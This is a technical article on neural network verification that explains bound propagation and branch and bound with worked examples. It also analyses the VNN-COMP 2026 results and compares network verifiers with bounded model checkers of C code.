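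Suppose an attacker may change two pixels. Let p and q be the changes as fractions of γ, so both lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = 1.5 + q − ReLU(p + q).

Interval analysis bounds the two terms separately. The smallest q is −1 and the largest ReLU output is 2, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5. This lower bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that m is always positive.

Bound propagation replaces the ReLU with straight lines. If the activation potential z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

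ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In this example z = p + q lies between −2 and 2, so the line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it gives

m ≥ 1.5 + q − (p + q)/2 − 1 = 0.5 + q/2 − p/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at p = 1, q = −1, where it equals −0.5. This bound is better than −1.5 because the line accounts for q appearing twice, but it is still negative. The verifier runs the network at that point and gets a margin of 0.5, so this was a false alarm.

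Branch and bound then splits the problem by the sign of z:

- If z ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, so m = 1.5 + q − p − q = 1.5 − p, which is at least 0.5.
- If z < 0, the ReLU outputs 0, so m = 1.5 + q, which is also at least 0.5.

Both limits are positive, so the region is safe. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer, from the output back to the input.

When a ReLU raises the margin, the verifier needs a line below it instead. LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works. For ReLU(p) − p/2, α = 0 and α = 1 both give a lower bound of −0.5, while α = 0.5 gives 0, the true minimum. The CROWN method picks α by a fixed rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves α for each undecided neuron by gradient descent.

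Splitting a neuron gives the same two cases that an SMT solver considers, and the number of subproblems can still double with every undecided neuron. But each bound takes little computation, and a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. A good bound also lets the verifier settle a subproblem without splitting its remaining neurons.

The order in which a verifier checks subproblems also affects its speed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network where the whole input region and both halves produce false alarms. Of the four quarters, two are safe, one produces another false alarm and one contains a real counterexample. The paper's tool, Oliva, starts with the subproblems most likely to contain a counterexample, which avoids two checks in this example. On small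 color images, Oliva was up to 80 times faster than existing verifiers, and it helped most when a counterexample existed.

### From Reluplex to NeuralSAT

Early network verifiers were much closer than later ones to the SMT solvers that bounded model checkers use. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities. It could leave a ReLU's condition unsatisfied at first, repair it later, and split the neuron into cases only if the repairs kept failing. DLV (Huang et al., 2017) also relied on an SMT solver. It replaced the continuous region with a finite set of small changes and followed them through the network layer by layer, so its guarantee depends on how well those changes cover the region.

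Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Those checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports a limit of 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks, and three tools solved all of them. PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Some of this speedup comes from faster hardware, but a change from days to seconds mostly reflects better methods.

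Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses branch and bound as well. It did not compete in 2026.

NeuralSAT is the most successful current tool with an SMT design. One part works like a SAT solver, choosing which neurons are on or off and learning from contradictions. The other part uses bound propagation, which replaces the arithmetic solver in an ordinary SMT solver. According to LeCates and Wu, NeuralSAT and αβ-CROWN use the same software library for bound propagation. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026, so the SMT architecture is still competitive, but only with the arithmetic solver replaced.

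### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, and the largest, the image classifier VGG16, had 138 million. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and no answer scored 0. The organizers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, for a possible total of 2,400.

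| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | αβ-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
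| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

αβ-CROWN solved 94% of the problems and Vibecheck 92%. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. In the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the main track had only 16 benchmarks. αβ-CROWN came first and PyRAT third in both years, while NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth.

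Errors explain part of that fall. If NeuralSAT had given no answer to the 94 problems it got wrong, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT. The "incorrect" column combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

The "proofs" column may include results that are not strict proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. NNV and n2v can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

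ACT's result on vision transformers looks suspicious. ACT reported all 200 problems safe, while αβ-CROWN proved only 123. On a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, ACT proved 35 problems safe and αβ-CROWN proved 127. A false proof on the transformer benchmark could easily go unnoticed, because the competition penalizes one only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's creators had already removed most images on which PGD succeeded.

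The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. αβ-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, but some of these allowed only one pixel to change. It solved just 38 of 60 problems in a benchmark of much smaller classifiers, though the benchmark's designers had deliberately included hard cases. In an earlier run by the same designers on 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, αβ-CROWN timed out on 5% overall and on 14% for the worst network.

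### When a counterexample counts

In earlier editions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the limits, to allow for rounding. This tolerance effectively enlarged the region being checked, and a safe region may not stay safe when enlarged. One tool could therefore prove the property while another reported an accepted counterexample, and both would count as correct.

The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on inputs. The organizers run the network on the reported input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running such files, and sort the result into three classes:

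| Input | Outputs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violate the property exactly | Full points, and any tool that reported "safe" is wrong |
| Inside the region | Violate it only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but no penalty for tools that reported "safe" |
| Outside the region | Any | Incorrect |

The two-pixel network from the harness shows the difference. Its correct class leads by x₀ − 7x₁, which is 0.2 for the original image (0.9, 0.1). With γ = 0.02499, the lead is always at least 0.2 − 8γ = 0.00008, so the network is robust. An input at distance 0.02509 makes the lead negative but lies 0.0001 outside the region. The new rule rejects this input, which the old rule could have accepted. The input (0.87501, 0.12499) lies inside the region and has a lead of 0.00008. It doesn't violate the property but comes within 10⁻⁴ of doing so, and it belongs in the middle class.

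Contradictory answers can therefore still earn full points. This seems to have happened in a benchmark of 50 cruise-control problems in the competition's second track. αβ-CROWN proved 34 of them safe, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples, although only 16 problems remained. None of the three tools received a penalty. The tolerance on outputs probably explains this.

### What attacks find and what they miss

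SuperSimple gives a good idea of how far simple methods go. It runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting, all on an ordinary processor. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as αβ-CROWN, but produced only 27% as many proofs.

One benchmark, a set of small text classifiers, inflates the first figure because SuperSimple found all 662 of its known counterexamples. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 345, which is 66% of the 520 that αβ-CROWN found.

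Nearly half of the remaining gap comes from two benchmarks. *SoundnessBench* contains counterexamples hidden from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, whereas αβ-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. The other benchmark contains traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1. The slope of each neuron's output is zero except at the jump between these values, so an attack cannot use the gradient to choose a direction. αβ-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one. No other tool found any, and no tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 properties.

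Unlike an attack, branch and bound can also prove a region safe, because it has only a finite number of subproblems to check (Zhang et al.).

### Software verifiers against network verifiers

Manino and colleagues cite a direct comparison by Matos and colleagues (2024), in which software verifiers timed out clearly more often than network verifiers. They also cite a matrix multiplication experiment in which software verifiers could not prove two algorithms equivalent for tensors larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

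Manino supplied versions of the networks built from SAT formulas to both competitions, so the results can be roughly compared. The VNN-COMP set has 100 networks for formulas with 2 to 100 variables, and a time limit of about 100 seconds per network. αβ-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100. ESBMC, with 15 minutes per program, solved 16 of the 96 programs in the C version, and none with more than eight variables.

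The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the network verifiers had graphics processors and did not have to model each rounding step, and the C set includes formulas with up to 144 variables. But the C set contains many formulas well within the range the network verifiers handled, so these differences can't explain most of the gap.

Network verifiers were also wrong less often. Excluding Agate's answers, less than 1% of all answers in the main track of VNN-COMP were incorrect, compared with 22% for the software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. The true rate for network verifiers may be higher, because most VNN-COMP problems have no known answer and a false proof can go undetected.

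### When checking the code is worth the cost

The best reason to check code is to find faults outside the network's mathematics. Manino and colleagues attribute two accidents to type conversion errors: the loss of a $370 million rocket and the failure of an air-defense missile that led to soldiers' deaths. Neither involved a neural network, but the code around a network can contain the same kind of error.

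The sigmoid table from the 2020 paper by Sena and colleagues shows how a memory fault could arise. The table has 4,000 entries, numbered 0 to 3,999, and the program returns 1 for any index of 4,000 or more. If a programmer wrote `index > 4000` instead of `index >= 4000`, an activation potential of exactly 20 would make the program read entry 4,000, which is past the end of the table. A network verifier has no table to check and would treat the neuron as an ordinary sigmoid with an output of almost 1. A bounded model checker with array checks turned on would look for an input that triggers the fault.

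Bounded model checking is also useful for quantized networks that run in fixed-point arithmetic. If a score overflows, the highest score can wrap around and become the lowest. The usual network verifiers calculate with real or floating-point numbers, so they would miss this unless someone modeled the overflow.

Unusual activation functions are a weaker reason to choose a code checker than they used to be. Bound propagation needs lines above and below every function, and someone has to derive and program them. Bright supports only ReLU, and Luna can optimize its lines for ReLU but not for the sigmoid. However, αβ-CROWN handles the sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions. A code checker still has the advantage when the activation function is a lookup table or a custom approximation in C, but loses much of it when the function calls math.h.

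These reasons matter most for microcontrollers. Manino and colleagues note that the networks on them tend to be small, but many are still too large for a bounded model checker to prove robust without splitting them into parts.

In that case it makes sense to divide the work. A network verifier can prove that the correct class wins by some margin, and a separate analysis can show that rounding can never eliminate that margin. A bounded model checker can look for memory and overflow faults and check individual layers and activation functions, on which ESBMC performs much better than on complete networks.

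In every case below, an attack should come before any attempt at a proof.

| Network size | Target hardware | What the user needs | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | An adversarial input, but no proof | Gradient attack, or a search without gradients if the neurons use step functions |
| Up to a few hundred parameters | Microcontroller | Proof for the deployed program | Bounded model checking of the deployed C code, with memory and overflow checks |
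| Up to about 1,000 neurons | Integer hardware with 6 to 10 bits | Proof for the quantized network | Bit-precise SMT encoding of the network, at minutes to hours per image |
| Thousands to millions of parameters | Microcontroller | Proof for the deployed program | Network verifier with a margin for rounding, plus bounded model checking of individual parts |
| Thousands to millions of parameters | Ordinary or graphics processor | Proof of robustness | Network verifier with a margin for rounding |
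| Tens of millions of parameters or more | Any | Proof of robustness | Network verifier on very small regions; for larger ones, a proof is unlikely |
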